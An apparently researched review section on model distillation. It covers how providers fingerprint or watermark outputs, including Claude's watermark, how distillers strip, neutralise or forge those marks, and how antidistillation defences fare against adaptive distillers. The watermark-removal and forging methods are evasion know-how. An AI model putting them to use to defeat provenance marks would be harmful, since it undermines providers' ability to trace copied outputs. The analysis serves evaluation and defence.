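The green-list watermark raises every green token equally, including ones that no student would learn to write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the effect on tokens that a student is likely to pick up. The team includes Savani and others who developed antidistillation sampling, and the method reuses its mathematics. Antidistillation sampling favours tokens that would raise a proxy student's error after training, while the fingerprint favours tokens that would raise the proxy's total probability of writing green tokens.

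If $q_t$ is the probability that the proxy gives to token $t$ and $S$ is the current green list, the adjustment to the teacher's logit is proportional to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big), \qquad L = \sum_{i \in S} q_i$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Suppose the proxy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first and third are green. Then $L$ is 0.65 and the adjustments are about 0.175, −0.195, 0.053 and −0.033. The more likely green token gets over three times the boost of the other, and the more likely red token gets the largest penalty. Computing the exact effect of training on each token would be slow, so Xu and colleagues assumed that the student's logits respond independently and equally to training. They proved that this holds exactly when only the last layer of the proxy is trainable.

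To test a suspect, they measure the average probability $g$ that it gives to green tokens across $n$ contexts, each with a different pair of preceding tokens. A cautious p-value is then

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If half the vocabulary is green and the measured average is 0.52, a thousand contexts give a p-value of 0.45, which is not significant, but ten thousand give about 0.0003. Even a very faint preference for green tokens becomes convincing evidence with enough queries, provided the contexts are all different.

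In one comparison on GSM8K mathematics problems, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and the green-list watermark gave 0.09. In a harder test, Xu and colleagues used a student from a different model family than the proxy and examined only its replies to text it had not trained on. They trained 100 students on text marked with each method and compared them with 100 trained on unmarked text. With the threshold set so that no unmarked student was flagged, the fingerprint identified 55 per cent of the copies and the green-list watermark 24 per cent. Even with no false alarms among 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, so a provider would want a much stronger result before accusing anyone.

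Marking greatly reduced the teacher's accuracy. At the setting that identified 55 per cent of the copies, the teacher solved only 67 per cent of the problems, compared with 88.8 per cent for the same teacher, unaltered, in the trace-rewriting experiments, although the conditions were not identical. No provider would accept such a loss of accuracy for all its customers, and Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only suspicious traffic. But the distiller's training set may then mix marked and unmarked replies, and both methods became less effective as the marked share fell. Xu and colleagues' mathematics training set had only 7,473 problems, so a distiller who collected millions of replies might be identifiable at a much milder setting.

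The fingerprint harmed students less than the green-list watermark did, so a distiller would find the fingerprint harder to notice. That suits a provider who only wants to prove copying, but not one who also wants to make the student worse. Sander and colleagues found that the trace is easier to detect when a student fits its training data more closely, so corruption that keeps the student from learning might also weaken the evidence of copying.

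### Canaries

Canaries, or unique planted items, are older than commercial chatbots. In late 2010 Google made up about a hundred meaningless search terms and set each to return an unrelated page. One of them, "hiybbprqag", returned a seating plan for a theatre in Los Angeles. Google engineers then searched for the terms at home, using Microsoft's browser with its data-sharing features turned on. Danny Sullivan of Search Engine Land reported in February 2011 that seven to nine of the planted results had appeared in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft replied that it learned from the clicks of users who had agreed to share them and did not copy Google's results. The canaries showed that information had passed from Google to Bing, but the companies still disagreed about whether this was copying.

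Genius, a song lyrics website, used a subtler mark. In some lyrics, it arranged straight and curly apostrophes to spell "Red Handed" in Morse code. In 2019 Genius told the Wall Street Journal that it had found more than a hundred examples of its lyrics in Google's search results. Google said it licensed lyrics from partners. One of them, LyricFind, said its staff might have taken Genius's versions from another website without knowing their origin.

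In both cases, the copied material was unchanged. A language model, by contrast, seldom repeats a training text word for word, though it is more likely to do so if the text occurred many times. Xu and colleagues note that models often fail to reproduce text from their training data and sometimes produce text that was not in it. A model trained on the provider's replies would therefore probably not reproduce a canary planted in only one of them. The provider could repeat the canary in thousands of replies, but a distiller who removes duplicates might delete it. If the suspect model does produce the canary, the provider still has to show that a model not trained on its replies would not have written it by chance.

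A canary can also be a behaviour, such as calling a fake tool or responding to a secret trigger like those Souly and colleagues planted. A provider could test a suspect model for the behaviour, but the test would fail if the rival's later training had removed it.

Some students also reveal their teacher by accident, by introducing themselves with its name. This is poor evidence of distillation, because a model could also learn the name from the many chatbot conversations on the web in which an assistant gives it. *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a forum post, proposes hiding a signature in the teacher's token probabilities instead, and gives evidence that students inherit it whether they train on probabilities or on text.

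### The watermark in Claude

Since August 2026, new Claude models have carried a text watermark, and by early December Anthropic had added it to many older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the EU AI Act as the reason and does not mention distillation. The method is a version of SynthID-Text and, like *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, controls the random numbers used to choose tokens. The sampler draws many candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the preceding tokens assign each candidate a 0 or a 1, and a candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0. As a result, more than half of the values assigned to the winning tokens are 1s, whereas chance would give half.

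The method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, whereas a green list distorts them. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, if Sydney is the only green token and $\delta$ is 2, its probability rises from 7 to 35 per cent. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) uses this difference to divide watermarks into biased and unbiased ones.

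Anthropic reports that it saw no effect from watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It also cites a Google DeepMind test on live Gemini traffic, in which users gave marked and unmarked replies similar ratings. But *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites studies of various watermarking schemes in which performance on later tasks dropped, models followed instructions less well, or their alignment shifted. User ratings could easily miss such effects.

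Claude's watermark has several weaknesses as a way to catch distillers. It marks code only lightly, because a program often leaves no choice of token, yet coding is one of the abilities that distillers wanted most. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the sampling settings. It is also uncertain whether a student model would inherit a detectable trace. Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding tokens its watermark uses. The reference version in Desyatirikov's experiments used four, and Pan and colleagues had already lost the trace of SynthID-Text in their students when it used two. A campaign that gathers billions of tokens repeats long sequences more often than their 200,000 pairs did, so it might still leave a trace.

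Outsiders can hardly check for the watermark without the key. Desyatirikov tried by having Claude complete sentences with one of four fruits. If the preceding tokens influence the choice, putting the same number just before the fruit should shift the choice the same way, however the sentence began. A published test of this kind found no such effect in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic lists that model as marked. This may be because a watermark can skip sequences that have already appeared, including those in the prompt, and Claude was copying the number from the prompt.

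Desyatirikov then gave Claude forty digits separated by spaces and asked it to write them together, so that the sequence would be new. On Fable, the average share of the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. It varied by only 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, neither of which was watermarked yet. By November, Anthropic had watermarked both. With the same prompts, the figure for Sonnet 5 had risen to 47 points, while Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change. But an unwatermarked Qwen model had varied by 59 points, so a large shift is not enough to show that a model is watermarked. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's result, but recorded the planned test as inconclusive because Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests and refused some digits more often than others.

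### Removing and forging marks

A green-list watermark is hard to remove by light editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that someone who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text in the most damaging way would still leave a $z$ of about 6.3. A complete rewrite removes the watermark. CREATe reports that within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says strips the watermark from Claude's text.

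A distiller only needs to keep the watermark's trace out of the student. Pan and colleagues tested three ways to do this. The distiller can have another model paraphrase the training data. It can also compare the student's predictions before and after training to work out which tokens the watermark favours, then paraphrase the data while steering away from those tokens. Or it can train on the marked text and subtract the learned preference from the student's logits during generation, which Pan and colleagues call neutralisation. The table gives median p-values for one student, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

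| Watermark and tokens tested | No removal | Plain paraphrase | Targeted paraphrase | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one preceding token, 30,000 | $8 \times 10^{-79}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list, two preceding tokens, 1 million | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, one preceding token, 30,000 | $2 \times 10^{-28}$ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

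Targeted paraphrasing left no trace, but the distiller has to rewrite the whole dataset, which costs money and loses some of what the teacher taught. Neutralisation is cheap and kept the student about as capable as one trained without any removal. Pan and colleagues' figures suggest that it left a weak trace, although they describe it as thorough. A weak trace becomes easier to detect as more text is tested, and in the first row the p-value fell from 0.099 at 10,000 tokens to 0.034 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000. If the trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a $z$ of about 7. The correction also acts outside the student's weights, so a distiller who publishes the weights, as many Chinese laboratories do, would publish the trace with them.

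The lead researcher did this work as an intern at Zhipu, using Zhipu's own GLM-4 as the teacher model. Anthropic later accused Zhipu and other laboratories of distillation.

Even ordinary further training weakens the trace. When Sander and colleagues trained a student further on human-written text, the p-value rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. That is still strong evidence, but the second training was short compared with a commercial model's. According to Pan and colleagues, distilling from several teachers at once, as US agencies say the Chinese companies did, can also make a copy harder to recognise because the teachers' marks can interfere with one another in the student.

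Anyone who can work out how a watermark is made can also forge it. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* notes that attackers can reverse-engineer some schemes and then remove or imitate the mark. In the method of Pan and colleagues, a distiller subtracts an estimate of the watermark's preference from the logits, and a forger would only have to add it. Someone could then fill a public dataset with text that appears to come from Claude, and an innocent laboratory might train on it. A more practical danger for the provider is that a company accused of distillation could claim this had happened.

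### What a positive test proves

A p-value of one in a million means that a model without marked training data would score at least this high about once in a million tests. It is not the probability that the suspected model had no marked training data. A provider that tests many models, languages and keys will eventually get a seemingly significant result by chance, unless it sets a strict threshold in advance.

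A sound positive test shows that some of the suspect's training text carried the provider's mark, but not how the text got there. People post chatbot replies online, and workers paid to write training examples sometimes paste them in. Since Anthropic marks text from every account, a laboratory that trains on recent web pages will take in marked text without sending Claude any requests. Claude also leaves its mark on text that it translates or heavily edits for someone else. Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive". The amount of marked text helps to separate these cases, because stray web pages can hardly explain a trace strong enough to suggest that a tenth of the fine-tuning data came from Claude. Using a separate key for suspected accounts would help more, since other customers' text would not carry that mark. Even then, the accused company might have bought the replies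 from a transfer station that sells its customers' conversations.

The provider must also persuade others that its test is sound. Publishing the key would make the mark easy to remove and forge, so an outside expert would have to run the test confidentially. Anthropic has begun to give selected organisations, including regulators and independent researchers, access to its detector. But that detector checks texts, and proving distillation requires a test designed for models, with the corrections that Sander and colleagues found necessary.

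No publicly known accusation of distillation has relied on a watermark or a canary. Anthropic based its February accusation on account records and patterns in the prompts, and the traffic it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek in its September report predates Claude's watermark. Account records show who collected the replies, and a watermark's trace in the finished model would show that someone used them for training, so the two together would make a much stronger case than either alone.

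Proof of copying may not be enough to win a lawsuit. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether distillation can be theft if nobody holds copyright in an AI's outputs. Genius faced a related difficulty when it sued Google and LyricFind for breach of its terms of service, because the copyright in the lyrics belonged to the songwriters and their publishers. American courts dismissed the case, ruling that copyright law overrode Genius's contract claim, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal.

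## Testing a defence against a distiller who adapts

Since proof of copying may not win a lawsuit, a provider may prefer a defence that makes the copy worse. Most of the evidence for such defences comes from their designers. In nearly all their tests, the distiller asked each question once and trained on every reply unchanged. A real distiller has good reason to inspect the data first, and the three US agencies say that distillers already check for countermeasures. An adaptive distiller responds to a defence by filtering, repeating or reweighting the outputs it collects. In 2026 several research groups tested defences against this kind of distiller.

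Earlier defences in other areas of machine learning security did well against a fixed attack and then failed when someone designed an attack with the defence in mind. Libon and colleagues point to defences for image classifiers, tools meant to stop image generators from imitating artists, and protections against prompts that make chatbots misbehave.

### What a test has to state

A claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies the distiller. Libon and colleagues describe a distiller by its query budget $Q$, the total number of requests it can send; its data budget $D$, the number of distinct prompts it has; and its interface profile $P$. The interface profile covers what the service lets a customer send, what the provider does to the reply, and what the customer gets back.

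Earlier tests sent each prompt exactly once, so they didn't separate the distiller's budget of prompts from its budget of requests. Writing prompts that draw out valuable reasoning takes work, whereas resending an old one costs only the fee for another reply. A distiller with 5,000 prompts and 10,000 requests can send every prompt twice, or send most of them once and use the remaining requests to retry those that got poor replies. A distiller with more prompts than requests has to choose which prompts to send.

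The interface profile matters because the same defence may work on one service and fail on another. Some services return log-probabilities, some summarise the reasoning, and some let the customer write the opening words of the model's reply (prefilling). DeepSeek offers prefilling, while Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In this scheme, whatever distillers do on their own machines counts as free, because the provider can't limit it. That includes cleaning the text, discarding bad replies and training the student. Counting this work as free is a simplification, since large-scale cleaning costs money.

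### Which scores to compare

The teacher's loss is the fall in the teacher's own score when the defence is on, which customers feel. The student's loss is the difference between a student trained on ordinary outputs and one trained on altered outputs. Neither shows whether distillation was still worthwhile. For that, a test also needs the undistilled baseline, the student's score before any training on the teacher's outputs. With these scores, one can compute the share of the benefit that the defence removed:

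$$\frac{S_{\text{ordinary}} - S_{\text{altered}}}{S_{\text{ordinary}} - S_{\text{undistilled}}}$$

A result of 0 means that the defence had no effect, and 1 means that the student gained nothing from distillation. Above 1, training on the altered outputs made the student worse than it was before.

How effective a defence looks can depend on whether the student's score before distillation is taken into account. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), a very small Qwen student averaged 24.3 per cent on three mathematics tests before distillation. It reached 38.0 per cent with ordinary traces and 30.7 per cent with traces from antidistillation sampling, which favours tokens that should harm a student. The defence looks weak if only the final scores are compared, because the student still reached 81 per cent of its score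 with ordinary traces, but it removed 53 per cent of the gain from distillation.

The baseline is also easy to get wrong. The same researchers report that Llama-3.2-3B, before distillation, solved 0.8 per cent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems in one experiment and 21.1 per cent in another, probably because the prompts differed. A raw model may be able to do the arithmetic but not give its answer in the form the test expects. If this brings the baseline close to zero, almost any training looks like a huge gain, and almost any defence seems to leave most of that gain in place.

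### Antidistillation sampling, tested again

Savani and colleagues reported that antidistillation sampling could make a student less accurate than it was before distillation, while the teacher still solved 70 per cent of the problems. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. They described the work as a proof of concept.

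Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three models and training procedure, using 5,231 GSM8K problems. They focused on five strengths of the defence at which the teacher kept at least 70 per cent accuracy, since few customers would accept less. In the original setup, when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20 points, the student's fell by about 40 per cent.

They first kept the original limit of one request per problem and only cleaned the text before training. Antidistillation sampling often leaves long runs of repeated nonsense, and removing these recovered much of the lost accuracy. At all five strengths the student finished above its undistilled baseline, so the distiller gained something even from the most heavily altered traces. Libon and colleagues compared several kinds of cleaning, and the best made the student's loss roughly equal to the teacher's, which removes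 the advantage the defence was designed to give. Discarding every trace with a wrong answer helped only marginally, which fits the idea that students learn mostly from the method and not from the result.

Extra requests helped the distiller further. When it could send twice as many requests as it had problems, and used the extra ones to replace wrong answers, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the three mildest strengths, which are the ones a provider would be most likely to use. When the distiller could send only as many requests as it had problems, repeating some questions and skipping others made little difference.

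Prefilling added about another five points at every query budget. With enough requests, the student then did almost as well at all five strengths as one trained on ordinary text. A prefilled opening makes the teacher more certain of what comes next, and the defence has little effect on tokens the teacher is nearly certain about. Libon and colleagues measured this directly and found that the defence changed the teacher's preferred token less often after a prefilled opening.

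These results concern one defence on one set of problems. The experiments did not vary the number of distinct prompts, and they did not test a service that returns log-probabilities or summarises its reasoning. Libon and colleagues wanted to show that modest changes in the assumed distiller can reverse the verdict on a defence. They showed this for the defence they tested, but they did not look for the strongest possible attack.

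### As many attempts as an honest customer needs

A provider could object that a test with four requests per problem is unfair, because any defence may fail if the distiller can try often enough. Libon and colleagues answer with what they call the matched-utility budget. The defence gives honest customers more wrong answers too, so they have to ask more often to get a right one. A distiller should be allowed at least as many attempts:

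$$Q = D \times (\text{average number of requests needed for a correct answer})$$

Suppose a defence leaves half the problems unaffected, so the teacher still solves them every time, but it solves each of the others only two times in five. The teacher's accuracy is then 70 per cent. Getting a correct answer takes one request for an unaffected problem and an average of two and a half for an affected one, or 1.75 across all problems. A distiller with 5,231 problems would therefore be allowed about 9,150 requests. A stronger defence makes more answers wrong and so increases the allowance.

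With this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the higher strengths. The figures are estimates interpolated between the budgets that Libon and colleagues tested. They count only problems that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, which were over 90 per cent of the total. Including the rest would have raised the average.

The argument assumes that an honest customer notices a wrong answer and asks again. Someone whose program fails its tests will notice, but someone who asks a factual question may believe the reply. The distiller in the experiment could always identify wrong answers, because GSM8K comes with correct ones. In fields where nobody has an answer key, retries help both sides less, and the honest customer may be worse off than the distiller.

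Libon and colleagues suggest that providers decide what to test against by starting from what a distiller could afford, using the cost of building a comparable model independently as a guide. The provider should test the interface it sells, and test again if that interface changes.

### Nine settings against a distiller who does nothing

As a first check, *DistillGuard* tests defences against a distiller who makes no effort to adapt, because a defence that fails this test doesn't need testing against a better distiller. The distiller sends each of 10,000 prompts once and trains on whatever comes back. The teacher is Qwen3-14B, with its separate reasoning mode turned off, and the student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The defences are the wrong answers described earlier, paraphrasing by a second model at three strengths, removing the working from each reply, and cutting replies off after 512 or 1,024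 tokens.

The framework has two measures. Distillation effectiveness (DE) is the student's score divided by the score of a student trained on unaltered replies, so a good defence lowers it. Distillation cost (DC) is the fraction of its score that the teacher loses. The table gives both as averages over tests of mathematics, programming and conversation.

| Defence | Student, mathematics (%) | Student, programming (%) | DE | DC |
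|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Strongest paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Only removing the working had a large effect, and only on mathematics. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret, because the mathematics test has 500 problems and the programming test 164, and chance alone can easily move either score by two points. Paraphrasing was the worst trade-off, because the second model broke some of the teacher's programs while rewording them and the student performed no worse as a result.

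The large effect is a little suspicious, because deleting the working from a finished reply should not change the answer, yet the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. The procedure must have lost or changed many answers, and the student trained on the resulting replies. The student's score of 31.4 per cent may therefore be lower than missing reasoning alone would make it.

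*DistillGuard* also doesn't report the student's score before distillation. A DE close to 1 could therefore mean either that a defence failed or that this already capable student had little to learn from the teacher. Jiang, who wrote the paper, concludes that a change that preserves a reply's meaning also preserves its value for distillation, but calls this an observation from a single pair of models in the same family. PART harmed students while keeping the content of the traces, which suggests that the rule isn't general.

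### A game between provider and distiller

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, put the distiller's response into the mathematics. They treat the problem as a minimax game, in which the provider moves first and picks the outputs that leave the distiller with the least, assuming the distiller then makes the best of them:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,]$$

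Here $v(x,y)$ is how much a student gains from training on reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The provider chooses $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, the distribution of replies it releases, which must stay within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original teacher's distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The distiller chooses $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the mixture of replies its student effectively trains on. The distiller can weight some replies more than others but can't invent new ones, so $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ must stay close to $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. If the distiller can't change the weights either, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ and the game reduces to the usual test.

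When one side's choice is fixed, the other's best reply has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\,e^{\eta v} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}$$

The distiller gives more weight to useful replies, and the provider makes them rarer. The constants $\eta$ and $\lambda$ depend on how far each side may depart from its starting point. If three equally common replies have values of 1, 0 and −1, and $\eta$ is 1, the distiller gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

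The provider still has to decide how to measure value. If it uses the effect of a reply on a proxy student's gradient, the formula gives the rule that antidistillation sampling approximates. Allouah and colleagues propose something cheaper. They count a reply as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does, $v = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_{\text{stu}}$, because the teacher probably knows something there that a student doesn't. Putting this into the provider's formula, and writing $\gamma$ for $\lambda$, gives

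$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\gamma}$$

They call this defence Product-of-Experts, or PoE. The provider applies it token by token, so customers in effect get a blend of its model and a weaker one. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the proxy gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the released probabilities are about 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, which makes the proxy's top token slightly more likely than the teacher's.

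The experiments used the same models as the original test of antidistillation sampling. A passive student trained on the traces without reweighting them, while an adaptive student trained on the same traces but gave more weight to those that seemed to help it. The accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
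| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.93 |
| GSM8K, PoE | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.64 |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.85 |
| MATH, PoE | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.33 |

Reweighting did not help students of the undefended teacher, so the gain came from undoing the defence and not from better training in general. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by five points and seemed to lower the student's by 23, but the adaptive student lost only five, the same as the teacher. PoE did slightly better, but the difference between 52 and 49 is about as large as the uncertainty from three training runs.

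PoE's clearer advantages are speed and readability. A language model graded whether a reader could check each step of a trace. It gave high marks to more PoE traces than antidistillation traces, and its grades agreed fairly well with human ratings of 30 traces. PoE was also less sensitive to a change of proxy. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a proxy half the size and kept the same settings, the teacher's accuracy fell to 78 per cent under PoE and to 21 per cent under antidistillation sampling. They then had to retune antidistillation sampling.

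They derive PoE from the formula for a fixed value of each reply. They also prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies, but not that PoE is the provider's strategy in that pair, so a better defence against adaptive students may exist. The adaptive student is also limited, because it needs some trustworthy solutions of its own to judge which traces help. Those are easy to find for school mathematics but harder for the newest abilities of a leading model.

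Allouah and colleagues also tried simple filters that discarded any trace with long repetitions or unexpected scripts. These recovered only 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 against PoE. Cleaning had worked much better for Libon and colleagues, perhaps because they removed only the spoiled passages and kept the good reasoning in each trace.

Allouah and colleagues found a more basic problem with another defence, trace rewriting, when they looked at the rewritten GSM8K training data its designers had published. Rewriting had cut the median trace from 240 words to two. Most traces were little more than bare answers, which explains why students had learned little more from them than from answers alone. A provider could get the same protection by returning only the answer, without paying to run a second model. This was not apparent from the scores, so anyone auditing a defence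 should also read some of its output.

### When training continues after distillation

Most tests stop once the student has trained on the teacher's text. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious competitor would then train the student with reinforcement learning, which might repair the damage from corrupted traces.

They tested antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its original value. The table gives the students' average percentage scores on three mathematics tests.

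| Student | Not distilled | Ordinary traces | 10% teacher loss | 30% teacher loss | 86% teacher loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before reinforcement learning | 24.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 30.7 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | 40.3 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 12.1 | 18.5 | 17.1 | 14.0 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 24.3 | 27.9 | 22.3 | 21.4 | not tested |

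For the Qwen student, the effect of the two milder settings disappeared. The Qwen model that had never seen the teacher's text reached 40.3 per cent through reinforcement learning alone, and ordinary distillation added only 0.3 points. This left almost no benefit for a defence to remove, so the result can't show that the defence failed, although Javaheri and colleagues take it as a sign that the defence breaks.

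The Llama student is the more informative case, because distillation on unaltered traces still added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. Both students trained on altered traces still ended up below the one that had never been distilled. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, though they suspect that the students just had a worse teacher, and they doubt that any provider would accept a 10 per cent loss of accuracy. On antidistillation sampling, at least, the evidence is more mixed than their title suggests. They still make a good case for testing students after reinforcement learning, since that is the model a competitor would release.

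### Small models and school mathematics

The teachers in these experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the students had 3 billion or fewer. Nobody has published a test at the scale of a leading laboratory, and it isn't obvious which way scale would change the results. A large laboratory can afford more requests and has good models to clean the outputs it collects. But it also wants abilities such as working through long programming tasks, where each retry is expensive and a correct result is harder to recognise than the numerical answer to a maths problem.

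There is little evidence outside mathematics. *DistillGuard* found that the defences it tried hardly affected programming. *JudgeStealer* (2026) studies the ability to grade other models' answers. The provider in that study retrained the teacher's last layer against a proxy student, much as DOGe does. This lowered the accuracy of a Qwen copy by 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on whether it graded answers singly, in pairs or in lists. Judging may be especially hard to protect because a verdict can be very short, which leaves little room to alter it.

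### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can accept most of this and still argue that corruption is worthwhile. Ngo and Chattopadhyay call their stylistic defence a low-cost deterrent that makes extraction and cleaning more expensive. A distiller may also find out only during training that the replies it paid for are poor.

The retests give this argument some support. A distiller who needs twice as many requests must pay twice as much and run twice the traffic through its accounts. It also repeats the same questions, which makes the campaign easier for the provider to notice. Cleaning and reweighting take computing power and skilled staff. Libon and colleagues count that work as free, so their results don't show how much it would burden a distiller.

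However, the surprise probably works only once, because a distiller who suspects corruption can train a small student on a sample before buying in bulk. The defence also makes generation take 2.93 times as long as normal. If a distiller doubles its requests, it pays twice as much, but the provider uses nearly six times the computing time that the original requests would have needed without the defence. The increase would be smaller for a provider whose proxy is tiny compared with its teacher.

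Libon and colleagues add that an overrated defence can be worse than none, because a provider that believes it is protected may stop looking for something better. Whether the added cost would deter a distiller depends on how large it is relative to the value of the copy. These experiments measure recovery in points of accuracy, but assessing deterrence requires a figure in money.

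## What corrupted outputs cost legitimate users and third parties

A provider cannot confine the damage to distillers. Corrupting every reply gives all its customers a worse service. The provider can spare most of them by corrupting only the replies to requests that a classifier flags, but customers flagged by mistake still get corrupted replies. In both cases, some of the damage also reaches people who use the student model trained on those replies.

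### Altering every reply

Researchers have measured the harm from altering every reply fairly well, because they report the teacher model's loss of accuracy in nearly every test of a defence. In one of the milder cases, antidistillation sampling lowered a teacher's accuracy on school mathematics from 87 to 82 per cent, which amounts to 50,000 more wrong answers per million questions.

A provider that looks only at average performance could choose a defence that makes the service much less useful to one group of customers. The wrong answers in *DistillGuard* lowered the teacher's mathematics score by up to 24 per cent but its programming score by only 1 per cent, probably because many of the programs written to be wrong still passed their tests. The strongest paraphrasing affected programming most, lowering that score by 12 per cent and the grade for conversation by less than 2 per cent.

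Customers can sometimes recover from a corrupted output by paying for another attempt, as Libon and colleagues assume, but some defences rule this out. *ADS-C* (2026), which adapts antidistillation sampling to classifiers, always returns the same altered reply to the same input, because a distiller could otherwise average many replies to recover the true one. A stronger variant changes the label for some inputs. An honest customer who repeats such a query gets the same wrong label every time, which may make it look reliable.

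These errors fall mainly on inputs where the model's confidence was already low, so customers with unusual material get most of them. The provider can, however, calculate the maximum loss of accuracy before deploying the method. The paper also suggests that consistent errors are arguably better than answers that change between queries. A customer with a difficult case might disagree, since changing answers at least show that the model's confidence is low.

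Altering every reply at least lets customers judge whether the service is worth its price, even if they don't know why it makes mistakes. The drop in quality shows up in their own trials and in any published benchmark of the live service.

### How rare distillers turn a good classifier into a poor one

Ngo and Chattopadhyay write that ordinary customers of their steered model would receive unmodified replies. That is true only if the detector used to identify distillers never flags a customer by mistake, and they treat its accuracy as outside the scope of their work. Even an accurate detector can flag more customers than distillers, because customers far outnumber distillers.

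The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose distillers send 0.05 per cent of all requests, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, 500 come from distillers, and the classifier catches 450 of them. Of the other 999,500, it flags about 1,000. About 69 per cent of the 1,450 flagged requests are therefore legitimate. In general, the legitimate share is

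$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+rb}$$

where $b$ is the distillers' share of requests, $r$ is the fraction of them that the classifier catches, and $f$ is the fraction of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change from the example | Distillers' requests flagged, per million | Legitimate requests flagged, per million | Legitimate share of flagged requests |
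|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 1,000 | 69% |
| Distillers send 0.005% of requests | 45 | 1,000 | 96% |
| Distillers send 0.5% of requests | 4,500 | 995 | 18% |
| Classifier catches 50% | 250 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Classifier catches all | 500 | 1,000 | 67% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 96% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% | 450 | 100 | 18% |

Catching more distillers hardly changes the result, which depends mainly on how the rate of wrong flags compares with the distillers' share of traffic. The second row also shows that if a defence succeeds and nine in ten distillers leave, nearly everyone it still deceives is a customer.

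A provider can't easily solve this by flagging only the most blatant cases, because it would then miss more distillers, and the steering defence had little effect unless it altered well over half of the replies. A second check is more promising. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes one for harmful requests. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes what it flags to a more accurate one, so the first can wrongly flag more requests. If a second check in the example cleared nine in ten of the legitimate requests and one in ten of the distillers', about 100 legitimate requests and 405 of the distillers' would remain flagged, and the legitimate share would fall to 20 per cent. This assumes that whatever caused the first classifier's errors doesn't also cause errors in the second.

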